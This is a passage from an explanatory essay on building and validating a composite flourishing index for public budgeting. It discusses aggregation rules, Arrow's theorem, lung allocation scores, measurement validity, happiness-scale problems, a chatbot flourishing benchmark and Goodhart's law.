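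The average favours B because the third group cares so much. By its own reckoning, the third group would lose 2.5 points if the city chose A, while the other two would gain 1 point each. A defender of the average would say that a fair method should take the size of these gains and losses into account, which a vote doesn't. A defender of the median would reply that a group can easily exaggerate how much it cares. If the third group's sincere weight were 0.7, the average would be 0.37 and A would win, but the group could make B win by reporting 0.9. The median would be 0.2 either way.

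The median is harder to use with several weights. Suppose each of three groups gives 0.6 to a different domain and 0.2 to each of the other two. The median for every domain is then 0.2, and the weights add up to 0.6 instead of 1. The city can scale them up to add to 1, but the rescaled weights do not, in general, keep the median's resistance to exaggeration.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It is natural to hope for a better rule that would avoid such conflicts. The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, for rankings, a rule with several modest-looking properties does not exist. The difficulty is easiest to see when three residents rank three priorities:

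- the first puts health above money and money above relationships;
- the second puts money above relationships and relationships above health;
- the third puts relationships above health and health above money.

Two of the three prefer health to money, two prefer money to relationships, and two prefer relationships to health. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle instead of a ranking for the city.

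Arrow considered every rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He asked that the rule work for any set of individual rankings and always produce a complete and consistent result. If everybody prefers one option to another, that option should rank higher in the result. The collective order of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. No single person should always get their way. Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all these conditions.

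The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it does not make democratic metrics impossible, although people sometimes cite it that way. If residents give scores, and a 7 from one resident means the same as a 7 from another, the city can add them up. Ranking the options by their totals can't produce circles, and the order of two options doesn't depend on a third.

This method assumes that scores are comparable, which Mrs Clarke's 8 gives us reason to doubt. People also tend to adjust their scores to the options they see. A resident who gives home visits a 6 may lower it to 4 after seeing a more attractive proposal, and then an irrelevant alternative can again affect the result. So scores avoid Arrow's result only to the extent that people use the scale consistently, which is an empirical question for survey research.

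Arrow's theorem also applies to domains, since each domain can be treated as a voter that ranks the programmes. If the council trusts its forecasts for health, money and relationships to rank the programmes within each domain, but not to show how much they differ, it faces Arrow's problem even if all residents agree on everything. A composite index avoids this by putting points of health and points of relationships on a common scale, a choice the council has to defend.

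### Models that vote on food donations

One working compromise is to accept a rule that breaks one of Arrow's conditions. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food from donors such as shops and deliver it to organisations that serve people in need. The nearest organisation is the easiest to reach, but another may serve poorer people or have waited longer. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) invited people with a stake in the service to help write the rule for deciding where each donation goes.

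Each participant built a computer model of their own views by comparing pairs of possible recipients, so that software could learn their priorities, or by writing their own scoring rule. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by Borda count. With three recipients, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place none, and the recipient with the most points ranks first overall.

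Suppose five models rank a food pantry, a shelter and a school. Three put the pantry first, the shelter second and the school last. Two put the shelter first, the school second and the pantry last. With two points for first place and one for second, the shelter wins with 7 points, ahead of the pantry with 6 and the school with 2. If the school then closes for the holidays, the pantry beats the shelter by three models to two and gets the food, even though no model's ranking of the two has changed. Arrow's theorem leads one to expect this failure of independence. It has some justification, because two models ranked the pantry below even the school, which indicates a stronger objection than ranking it just below the shelter. The failure is probably tolerable for a truckload of bread, but a charity allocating something more valuable would have to worry about people adding weak candidates to change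 the result.

*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved procedural fairness. Those are good reasons for people to accept a rule, but they don't show whether the food reached the people who needed it most. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests combining models from many contributors in a similar way, though its own test systems were assembled and run centrally. It also raises the possibility of weighting decisions by how much each contributor's model adds to the system. A council should be wary of that idea, since it would give the most say to whoever could supply the best model.

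### The same weights, week after week

Unlike a vote on a single programme, the weights in an allocation system apply to every case that follows, so the same people can lose each time. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study this problem for systems that score and rank in *The End Justifies the Mean*. Their standard is proportional. If a group makes up 40% of the voters, the system's rankings should agree with the group's own on at least 40% of all pairs of cases, averaged over time.

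Averaging people's weights can fail this test completely. Suppose 60% of residents want to rank housing applicants by longest wait, and the other 40% by shortest wait because they want to help people before they settle into poor housing. The average favours the longest wait less strongly than the majority does, but it produces the same ranking, so every week the minority loses on every pair of applicants.

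Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean. They represent each set of weights as an arrow and choose the arrow with the smallest sum of squared angles to everybody's arrows, counting each group by its size. The two groups' arrows point in opposite directions, and the best compromise lies 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 degrees from the minority's. If applicants' characteristics vary evenly in all directions, the share of pairs of applicants that two arrows rank the same way is 1 minus the angle divided by 180. The compromise therefore matches the majority's ranking on 60% of pairs and the minority's on 40%, the same as each group's share of people.

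In this extreme case the result is strange. An arrow 72 degrees away from "longest wait" gives some other characteristic that neither group mentioned, such as family size, about three times as much weight as waiting time. Both groups get their quota of agreement largely by chance. When the groups disagree less sharply, the compromise is easier to recognise.

Residents who choose weights for a flourishing index would seldom be this far apart, because nearly everybody wants more health and more friendship. But under a fixed budget, more money for health usually means less for everything else, so two groups that disagree only about which domain matters more can be opposed on almost every choice. The formal guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it requires options to vary evenly in all directions. Baharav and colleagues report that the angular mean also performed well in tests without that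 even spread, so it may still help.

The researchers compared five rules on three sets of real preferences, including those from the food-donation study. In the original data, people's weights were fairly similar, and every rule easily met the proportional standard. When the researchers selected voters who disagreed more, the angular mean did substantially better than the ordinary average and often better than Borda count. A rule that adapts to each batch of cases did best, but it has no fixed weights that a resident could look up. It therefore makes sense to measure how much residents disagree before choosing a formula. If they largely agree, the ordinary average is easier to explain and almost as fair.

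### The American lung allocation score

The United States has used publicly discussed weights for decisions with much higher stakes. Since March 2023, a composite score out of 100 has determined who is offered a donated lung first. Before that, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, sorted patients into classes by distance from the donor, blood type and other characteristics.

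In 2020 the network put an exercise online to find out what people thought should count. Participants saw two considerations at a time, such as medical urgency and survival after the transplant, and rated from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme) how much more one mattered than the other. Software turned these comparisons into weights using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. In *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, Alcorn (2020) reports 196 participants, of whom 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients, mostly transplant recipients and their relatives. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise. Alcorn warns that it was not an opinion survey.

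A simple average would have favoured the hospital professionals' answers, so the report also gave six groups of participants equal weight. The table compares the result with an estimate of the weights implicit in the old rules, the final weights from the responsible committee's own exercise (OPTN, 2021), and the weights in the score at its launch.

| Consideration | Old rules | Community | Committee | Launch |
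|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency on the waiting list | 7 | 18 | 29 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 13 | 25 |
| Biology that makes matching hard | 5 | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Age under 18 | 4 | 22 | 31 | 20 |
| Having donated an organ | – | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Distance and efficiency | 81 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

A weight can be interpreted only if one knows the range it covers. The 81 for distance comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and it would be far lower over realistic distances.

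According to OPTN's proposal, the committee simulated the effects of several sets of weights rather than simply adopting the community's. It looked for the points where changing a weight stopped helping. For instance, giving children a weight above 20 barely improved their chances of a transplant any further. Giving equal weight to urgency and later survival produced the best combined survival. In the simulations, waiting-list deaths fell from 435 to 260, and the median distance a lung travelled rose from 195 to 353 nautical miles. The committee also extended its measure of survival from one year to five because several participants objected that one year was too short.

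This is a better way to choose weights than an abstract questionnaire, since hardly anyone knows what a weight of 15 will do to patients. But the committee's choices could only be as good as the simulation. Patients with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs are suitable for patients of any blood type. The old rules generally protected type O patients by giving priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor. The new score replaced this priority with a weight of 5 for blood type, but it awarded those 5 points on a steep curve that reserved most of them for patients whom almost no donor would match. Type O patients, who are incompatible with about half of donors, received only 9.1% of the possible points, or 0.455 out of 5.

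In the first three months, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while they rose for every other blood type. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, traces part of the mistake to the simulation, which had predicted an increase because it let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because of the simulation's results. In September 2023 the committee left the weight at 5 and changed the curve so that type O patients received the full 5 points.

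The change helped type O patients. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, reports in *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* that they received 11.6% more lung-only transplants in the first three months. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared longer periods before and after the change and adjusted for differences between the patients. They found that type O patients' transplant rate rose by 29%, though it was still the lowest of any blood type. They estimate that if the revised score had been in force from the start, about 58 more transplants would have gone to type O patients and about 49 fewer to type A patients over six and a half months. Total deaths on the waiting list would have been about the same, roughly 105. The revision was therefore mainly a decision about fairness between patients,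 which simulation could inform but not settle.

The public was asked how much biology should matter, and the final weight of 15 was close to its answer. But nobody asked it about the curve, which changed a type O patient's blood-type points by a factor of eleven. A council could make the same mistake with a flourishing index if it consults residents only on weights. It might give loneliness a weight of 20, for example, but use a scale on which ordinary loneliness barely affects the score.

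Adding points also has a limit that changing the weights can't remove. The score gives separate points for height and blood type, which both affect matching. Suppose half of all donors suit a patient's blood type and half suit her height. If the two are unrelated, only a quarter suit both, so the score adds difficulties that in fact multiply. *Proposed scoring system may enhance equity in organ transplantation* (MLO, 2024) describes an alternative by researchers in Cleveland, who found significant inequity by blood type and height and would score the combination of traits instead. Debt, illness and isolation may well compound each other similarly, and a weighted sum would then understate how badly off someone with all three is.

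### Dashboards for a machine

A dashboard, such as the ONS's, shows indicators side by side and leaves these choices to its readers. States disagree about whether a headline number is desirable at all. But a program that must choose one budget needs some rule for trading one indicator against another, whichever format its builders give it.

Without such a rule, it can discard only options that are worse than another on every indicator. Programmes A and B would both remain, since each is better than the other on at least one. Adding indicators makes it harder to rule anything out. If scores vary independently, the chance that one of two programmes beats the other on every indicator is one in four with three indicators, one in 64 with the seven headline measures that ONS now publishes, and almost zero with its full set of 59.

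The builders then have to add a rule for trading off the indicators. They can rank the indicators by priority, set minimum levels, or train the program to imitate officials' past decisions, which makes the trade-offs hardest to see. Explicit weights are easier to criticize. The old lung system had none, but analysts could infer from its decisions that distance dominated everything else, which is not what patients, professionals or the committee said they wanted.

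A council does best to have the program calculate the index under several rules, show each indicator separately, and report where the answer changes. With weighted arithmetic means, programme A wins if the weight on relationships is below 0.4. With weighted geometric means, which use the weights as exponents, it wins only below about 0.24. Councillors who think relationships deserve more than 0.4 can choose B, and those who think they deserve less than 0.24 can choose A, without agreeing on an exact weight or a formula. Councillors whose weights fall between the two have to decide how far being healthy and solvent makes up for being alone.

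## Testing whether the measure tracks flourishing

Before a program ranks budgets by an index built from residents' answers, someone has to test the index's construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. The construct is what the measure is a proxy for, such as loneliness, intelligence or flourishing.

Social scientists have long tested questionnaires in this way. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply the same tests to algorithmic systems. They argue that many of the harms described in the literature on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the data used to measure it. Computer scientists usually test how well a model predicts new cases. This can't reveal the mismatch, because the new cases use the same proxy. A model may predict arrests accurately and still be a poor guide to who commits crimes, since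 some arrests are false and many crimes never lead to an arrest.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity. The table applies them to an invented example, a loneliness score that a city calculates from records of how often people use buses, libraries and day centres.

| Aspect | What the city should ask about the score |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible to people who know the residents? |
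| Content validity | Do the records cover everything that makes up loneliness, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with an established loneliness questionnaire? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it mostly pick up something else, such as disability? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that it leaves out, such as requests for a home visitor? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-established findings, such as more loneliness after bereavement? |
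| Consequential validity | What happens to residents once the city uses it? |

This score would probably fail the content check, because a resident with a car and a large family barely appears in the records. Passing a single check proves little, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. Agreement with another measure can mislead, since two risk scores based on arrests will agree about crime while sharing the same flaw. Specialists disagree most about the last check, which concerns the consequences of using a measure. Some would treat consequences as a matter of ethics rather than validity, because a thermometer stays accurate when a doctor misuses it. The distinction matters little in practice for an allocation score, because the city calculates the score only to act on it.

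A measure also has to be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A model based on pupils' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Britain's Universal Credit, a benefit that depends on income, had a similar fault. It added up the wages received in monthly periods starting from the date of the claim, so a worker paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn twice her salary. Developers could have found the fault by moving the start date and checking whether the measured income changed.

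### Oregon's first list of treatments

The easiest way to check a measure is to look at the results it produces. In 1990, this check stopped Oregon from rationing medicine by a faulty ranking. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line, and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. A commission had to rank about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments so that the legislature could fund everything above a cutoff.

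The commission held public meetings and surveyed about 1,000 residents by telephone. They rated how bad various symptoms and disabilities would be, on a scale from death to good health. Doctors estimated how far each treatment would improve a patient's condition, and the commission combined these estimates with the public's ratings and the costs:

priority figure = cost ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

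Treatments with lower figures ranked higher. David Hadorn, an American physician, listed some of the results in "Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon" (1991).

| Treatment | Gain | Years | Cost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | 372 |
| Splints for jaw joints | 0.16 | 5 | $99 | 376 |
| Removal of the appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | 377 |

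An ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, can kill the woman. Oregon could have capped about 105 teeth for the price of one operation to treat it. Capping the teeth would produce 105 × 0.08 × 4, or about 34 units of benefit, and the operation 0.71 × 48, also about 34. The formula therefore treated the two as equally good uses of the money.

Hadorn thought the method conflicted with the rule of rescue, people's sense of a duty to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. Other commentators blamed rough cost and outcome data. Better data might have separated these particular treatments, but the formula would still have let enough small benefits outweigh a life. The survey could not show whether Oregonians accepted that tradeoff, because respondents rated health states one at a time and never compared capped teeth with a death.

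The commission abandoned the formula. It sorted treatments into 17 categories, such as treatments that prevent death and restore full health, and ranked the categories by their value to patients and society. Within each category it ranked treatments mainly by expected benefit, then moved individual treatments by hand if their position looked wrong. In 1992 the federal government rejected the revised plan, partly because the telephone ratings could reflect stereotypes about life with a disability. Oregon removed those ratings and won approval in 1993.

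The commissioners made the list more sensible by moving treatments by hand until it looked right, but after that, its looking right was no longer evidence that the method worked. Inspection also catches only obvious errors, such as ranking a sore jaw above appendicitis. Hardly anyone could tell that a neighbourhood's flourishing score of 6.8 should be 6.3.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

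American hospitals used a flawed algorithm for years because its results looked plausible. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). It helped hospitals choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier appointments. The hospitals wanted to select the patients with the greatest needs, but the algorithm predicted which patients would cost the most.

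Obermeyer and colleagues obtained records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. They compared each patient's score with measures of health that did not depend on spending, including chronic illnesses, blood pressure and blood sugar. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Only 18% of the patients above it were Black. The researchers calculated that the share would have been about 47% if the hospital had replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it.

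The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed its bias. The bias came from choosing cost as the outcome to predict. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because Black patients had poorer access to care and less reason to trust it.

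To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the same data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14% of a model's top group when it predicted total cost and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of health and cost. In the manufacturer's national data, this version reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

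The new label was still a proxy. A chronic illness appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may be sicker than even the corrected score indicates. The programme was also meant to help the patients who would benefit most, who are not necessarily the sickest. But the experiment shows that a public body can learn a lot by training its model on several plausible labels and comparing whom each version would select. A city that ranked pensioners by predicted spending on social care would probably miss Mrs Clarke, who costs the council little because she rarely asks it for anything.

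### Records with two meanings

Among people who have equal access to care, cost at least tends to rise with need. With some other records, it is unclear whether an increase is good or bad. Ruan and colleagues warn that more sickness absence or more use of support services can mean either that conditions are getting worse or that people find it easier to get help.

Suppose 5,000 residents are in serious distress and 20% of them use the city's counselling service, so it has 1,000 users. The next year it has 1,300. Distress may have spread to 6,500 people, with the same 20% using the service. Or the number in distress may have stayed at 5,000 while shorter queues raised the share using the service to 26%. A program that counted every extra user as a sign of distress would score the shorter queues as a failure, while one that counted every user as a success would score the spread of distress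 as progress.

The city can distinguish the two cases by surveying a random sample of residents, including those who never contact the service. Ruan and colleagues want to use administrative records partly because surveys are costly and slow, but that argument is weaker if the city needs surveys to interpret the records. A reasonable compromise is to survey every year or two and use the records in between, as long as the rules for getting help stay the same.

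Help that people have already received also distorts the records. Suppose a visitor notices that a widower has stopped eating and gets him treatment that keeps him out of hospital. The records then show an isolated man who stayed well, and a model trained on enough such cases will classify isolated widowers as not needing visits. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) examines how such effects combine with measurement errors, selection bias and information missing from the data to make an outcome misleading as a label.

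### Stretching the happiness scale

Asking people to rate their lives avoids having to guess their wellbeing from their bus journeys or counselling sessions. But averaging their answers assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Suppose everyone on one estate answers 6, while on another estate half the residents answer 4 and half answer 7. The first estate has the higher average rating, 6 against 5.5, but the second would have higher average wellbeing if the step from 6 to 7 were larger than the two steps from 4 to 6 combined.

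| Value given to answers of 4, 6 and 7 | First estate | Second estate |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 4, 6, 9 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The second row stretches the top of the scale by assuming that the difference between a 6 and a 7 is three points instead of one. The answers are the same, and a 7 is still better than a 6, but the second estate now has the higher average. We can't tell from the survey alone which row is right.

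The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2014) that the problem is more general. They consider surveys that offer three answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Each answer covers a range, and the survey doesn't record where in the range a person falls. In one of their examples, 55% of each of two groups are "not too happy". In group A, 25% are "pretty happy" and 20% are "very happy". In group B, 30% are "pretty happy" and 15% are "very happy".

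Group B could be happier on average, even though group A's answers look happier. Suppose happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and both groups draw the lines between the three answers at 0 and 1. The curves that fit these percentages average −0.18 for group A and −0.14 for group B. Group A's curve has to be wider to put more people at the top and the same number at the bottom, and a wider curve also extends further into misery.

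The general result concerns two groups whose happiness follows the same kind of curve, with centres *m*₁ and *m*₂ and spreads *s*₁ and *s*₂. For any level of happiness, one can ask what share of each group falls below it. The two shares are equal at

*u*\* = (*m*₂*s*₁ − *m*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

The comparison favours the first group on one side of *u*\* and the second group on the other. Stretching the scale far enough on one side therefore reverses which group has the higher average, and the stretched scale still fits every answer. The only exception is when the spreads are exactly equal, which almost never happens in real data.

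Bond and Lang reversed several well-known findings in this way. One came from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that used a lottery to offer families in poor areas vouchers for housing elsewhere. Under the usual assumptions, families offered a voucher for a low-poverty area were happier on average. They were not happier on average under a moderately lopsided curve, in which the happiest people differ from one another more than the unhappiest do. In a ranking of countries by happiness, Ghana moved from first place to third from last as the assumed curve changed, while Great Britain stayed between second and eighth. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) extended the exercise to nine areas of research and reversed the standard result in each. Its tests also consistently rejected the assumption that people translate happiness into answers in the same way.

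Such a reversal is possible but not necessarily likely. To reverse the finding that American women became less happy relative to men after the 1970s, Bond and Lang needed a curve on which all the "very happy" people lie within 0.02 points of one another, while the unhappiest 5% lie more than 250 points below them. Few people would describe happiness that way. There is also some evidence that people space their answers fairly evenly. In an experiment by the economist Andrew Oswald, men and women rated their own height from 0 to 10, and within each sex the ratings rose roughly in a straight line with actual height. Bond and Lang reply that happiness, unlike height, has no agreed unit against which to check the ratings.

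Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tried to measure how unevenly people use scales. They conclude from new experiments that the unevenness is mild, and they recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers to see what difference it makes. In an earlier version with more than 30,000 estimates (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025), they found that mild unevenness seldom changed whether something appeared to raise or lower well-being, but made comparisons of effect sizes unreliable.

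If that is right, life satisfaction is a better guide to whether a scheme helps than to which of two schemes helps more, and a budget program has to compare schemes. Suppose one scheme moves 100 people from 3 to 4, and another with the same cost moves 110 people from 7 to 8. If the two steps are equal, the second scheme does more good. If the step from 3 to 4 is 15% larger, the first does. The WELLBY gives both steps the same value, £13,000, so an appraisal based on it should report whether its conclusion would change if the steps differed modestly in size.

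People may also use the same scale differently. Some avoid the ends, and some have lowered their standards to fit their circumstances. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, used calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone, to detect such habits. Among about 3,350 online respondents, they found substantial differences that were related to demographic characteristics, and correcting for them changed some standard results. A city could add a few calibration questions to its survey at little cost. These would help adjust the scores of a resident who never gives anything a 10, but probably not those of a resident whose standards have dropped because they have forgotten what it was like to go out.

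A council can avoid some of the difficulty by publishing the share of residents who give each answer and aiming to reduce the number who answer 4 or below. Bond and Lang accept this approach if policymakers care about the categories themselves. They also note that their objection doesn't apply to conditions that people either have or don't have, and they regard the fall in psychological problems as the best evidence that Moving to Opportunity helped. Bond complained in a university news release (Paul, 2019) that people find a single summary score "really seductive".

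### Grading chatbots on flourishing

A public body that offers residents an AI adviser may want to test the adviser as well as the survey. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which grades language models on how well their answers support flourishing. Researchers at Gloo, a technology company that serves faith organisations, and two partner organisations built the benchmark. They took VanderWeele's six domains and added faith and spirituality, although VanderWeele treats religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a component of it.

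The original test had 1,229 questions covering seven dimensions of flourishing. More than three quarters have fixed answers, many of them from standard tests in subjects such as medicine and philosophy. The rest ask for advice, such as how to tell whether one is becoming too isolated. Other language models, acting as experts, grade this advice against yes-or-no criteria. A judge for another dimension can grade the same answer if it seems relevant, so pension advice that recommends talking to one's family can earn marks for relationships. The score for each dimension is the geometric mean of the results for its fixed-answer questions, its advice questions, and relevant advice given on other topics. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

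Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100, below their target of 90, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Their results raise doubts about convergent validity. On character, GPT-4o mini got 6% of the fixed-answer questions right but scored 85 for its advice. Guessing among four options would get about 25% right, so the 6% may reflect the format of the questions more than the model's moral judgement. On health, the small model Llama 3.2 1B answered 23% of the factual questions correctly and o3 answered 78%, yet their advice scored 88 and 92 respectively. Everyday advice may be easier than a medical exam, but the judges may also have rewarded fluent answers without noticing mistakes.

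Scores have since risen. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), published in June, covers 36 models, and the top four score 83 or 84. It is unclear how much of the rise is real improvement. The average score for faith rose from 35 in July 2025 to 79 in December, but Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) describes a shorter test of 807 questions and a largely new set of models.

Repeated tests of the same models are more informative, and Gloo has published five. Three of the overall scores did not change between December and June. GPT-5.1's score fell from 83 to 79, largely because its accuracy on the character questions dropped from 83% to 37%. Gloo also found that its judges had begun to treat more answers as relevant to faith, but could not explain why. A change of a few points may therefore come from the judges or the questions, and a council should not choose between two chatbots on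 that basis.

Gloo also grades answers to the same questions from a Christian perspective, using judges that reward biblical grounding. In June every model scored lower on this version, and the best score was 78. GPT-5.2 scored 4 points lower and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19 points lower. The two versions measure different conceptions of a good life, so both results could be correct. But a council can't say that a chatbot "supports flourishing" without specifying whose conception it used. Gloo also develops its own models, and in December those it had trained on Christian material scored far above other models on the Christian version, which is a good reason for an independent test.

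All these scores describe answers, and an answer affects someone's life only if she acts on it and it suits her circumstances. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether people flourish as a result would require following them over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises research in which people report following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes, though they seldom adopt poorly justified moral advice. This doesn't establish that people who follow the advice end up better off.

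A city could test whether a benchmark score tracks flourishing by holding a lottery among residents who apply to use an advice chatbot, offering it to half of them immediately and the rest a year later. Before the second group gains access, the city would ask both groups about their friendships, health and money, and check records such as rent arrears. Trying several chatbots this way could also show whether those with higher benchmark scores help residents more. Until someone has shown that they do, a high score can help a city choose which chatbots to try, but it is a poor reason to skip the trial.

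## What happens when a machine optimises the measure

A measure may pass all these tests, but they check it on residents whose lives no program has shaped to produce a high score. A program that searches thousands of budgets for the highest score will favour budgets that are good for residents, but also budgets that the measure scores too highly. How much residents gain depends on what kind of errors the measure makes and how hard the program searches.

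### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a metric can break its link with the goal. These often occur together, and all matter more as optimisation pressure increases.

Regressional Goodhart occurs with any imperfect metric. A home-visit scheme can rank first in the city's forecasts because it is good or because the forecasters overestimated it, and when many schemes are compared, usually both are true of the winner. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best.

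Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to situations unlike any in which the metric has been checked. Suppose survey data show that people who have company five times a week are more satisfied than people who have it once. A program fits a straight line to the data and books forty visits a week for a lonely pensioner. The line may be a good approximation only for small numbers of visits, or the relationship itself may change at some point, when visits become an intrusion. This is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the city's data come from ordinary lives, and almost nobody has forty visits a week.

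In causal Goodhart, raising the metric breaks its connection with the goal. People who volunteer may have better friendships partly because good health makes both volunteering and friendship easier. If the city offers a free leisure pass to anyone who registers as a volunteer, registrations will rise, but friendships may not improve.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. A care company paid according to its residents' ratings might hold the survey the morning after a party, or avoid taking in people likely to be unhappy. Officials can do much the same with their own figures.

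### How much of a predicted gain is real

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest of the four to calculate. Let *G* be a scheme's true effect on average life satisfaction, *e* the error in the city's forecast, and *M* = *G* + *e* the forecast itself. Suppose that *G* and *e* are independent of each other and that both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero. If the forecast for a scheme is *m*, its expected true effect is

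E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*e*))

where Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely something is spread. If true effects and errors have the same variance, the expected effect is *m*/2, so half of any measured gain is real. This follows from symmetry. *G* and *e* have identical distributions and add up to *m*, so on average each accounts for half of it. If the errors have three times the variance of the true effects, only a quarter of the gain is real.

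Searching through more schemes still helps. The table assumes that true effects and errors each have a standard deviation of 0.1 points of life satisfaction, and that the city picks the scheme with the highest forecast.

| Schemes compared | Forecast gain of the winner | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

The chosen scheme always delivers half its forecast effect, so the shortfall grows in absolute terms as the city searches longer, but residents are better off with the longer search. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this kind of result benign. It also shows that as the city becomes more selective, the correlation between forecast and true effect among the remaining schemes falls towards zero. The forecast therefore becomes nearly useless for choosing between the best-looking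 schemes, even though those schemes are much better than average. The common wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is close to the truth here, but pursuing the target has done no harm.

Forecasters who know roughly how large their errors are can correct for them by shrinking every forecast towards zero. If the evidence is equally good for every scheme, this reduces the predicted gain but doesn't change which scheme comes first. If some forecasts rest on a large trial and others on a few interviews, the city should shrink the interview-based forecasts much more, and a different scheme may come first.

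### Rare but very large errors

The calculation becomes much less reassuring if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose, in the same example, that one scheme in every thousand has a serious data mistake, such as a spreadsheet that records "99" for people who refused to answer, and that the mistake adds 3 points to its forecast. A search through ten schemes will almost certainly not include one, and the expected true gain is still about 0.11. A search through 1,000 schemes has a 63% chance of including at least one. If it does, the program will almost certainly choose a scheme with a mistake, and the true effect of that scheme will be close to zero on average. Overall, the expected true gain from searching 1,000 schemes is about 0.10, slightly less than from searching ten, while the forecast gain averages about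 2 points.

With a heavy tail, a longer search would keep finding larger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, choosing only options with extremely high scores ends up no better than choosing at random. If true effects were as prone to extremes as errors, half of the gain would still be real, by the symmetry argument. But home visits can only help so much, whereas data errors have no similar limit. The life satisfaction scale stops at 10, which limits the damage, but a 3-point error is already ten times the effect assumed earlier for weekly visits.

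*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for errors of this kind. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which would be very high for a survey measure, selecting anything narrower than about the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, a city would need a correlation of about 0.99995. A program that picks one budget from thousands is far more selective than a top 1% cutoff.

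The result can be worse than random if the measure's largest errors occur where people's lives go worst. Suppose a program finds that closing a hostel raises the city's average life satisfaction. Surveys no longer reach the residents, who have moved away or are sleeping in doorways, so the more miserable they are, the more the average overstates the benefit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when errors depend on the goal in this way, continued optimisation can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad, even if the errors average out to zero.

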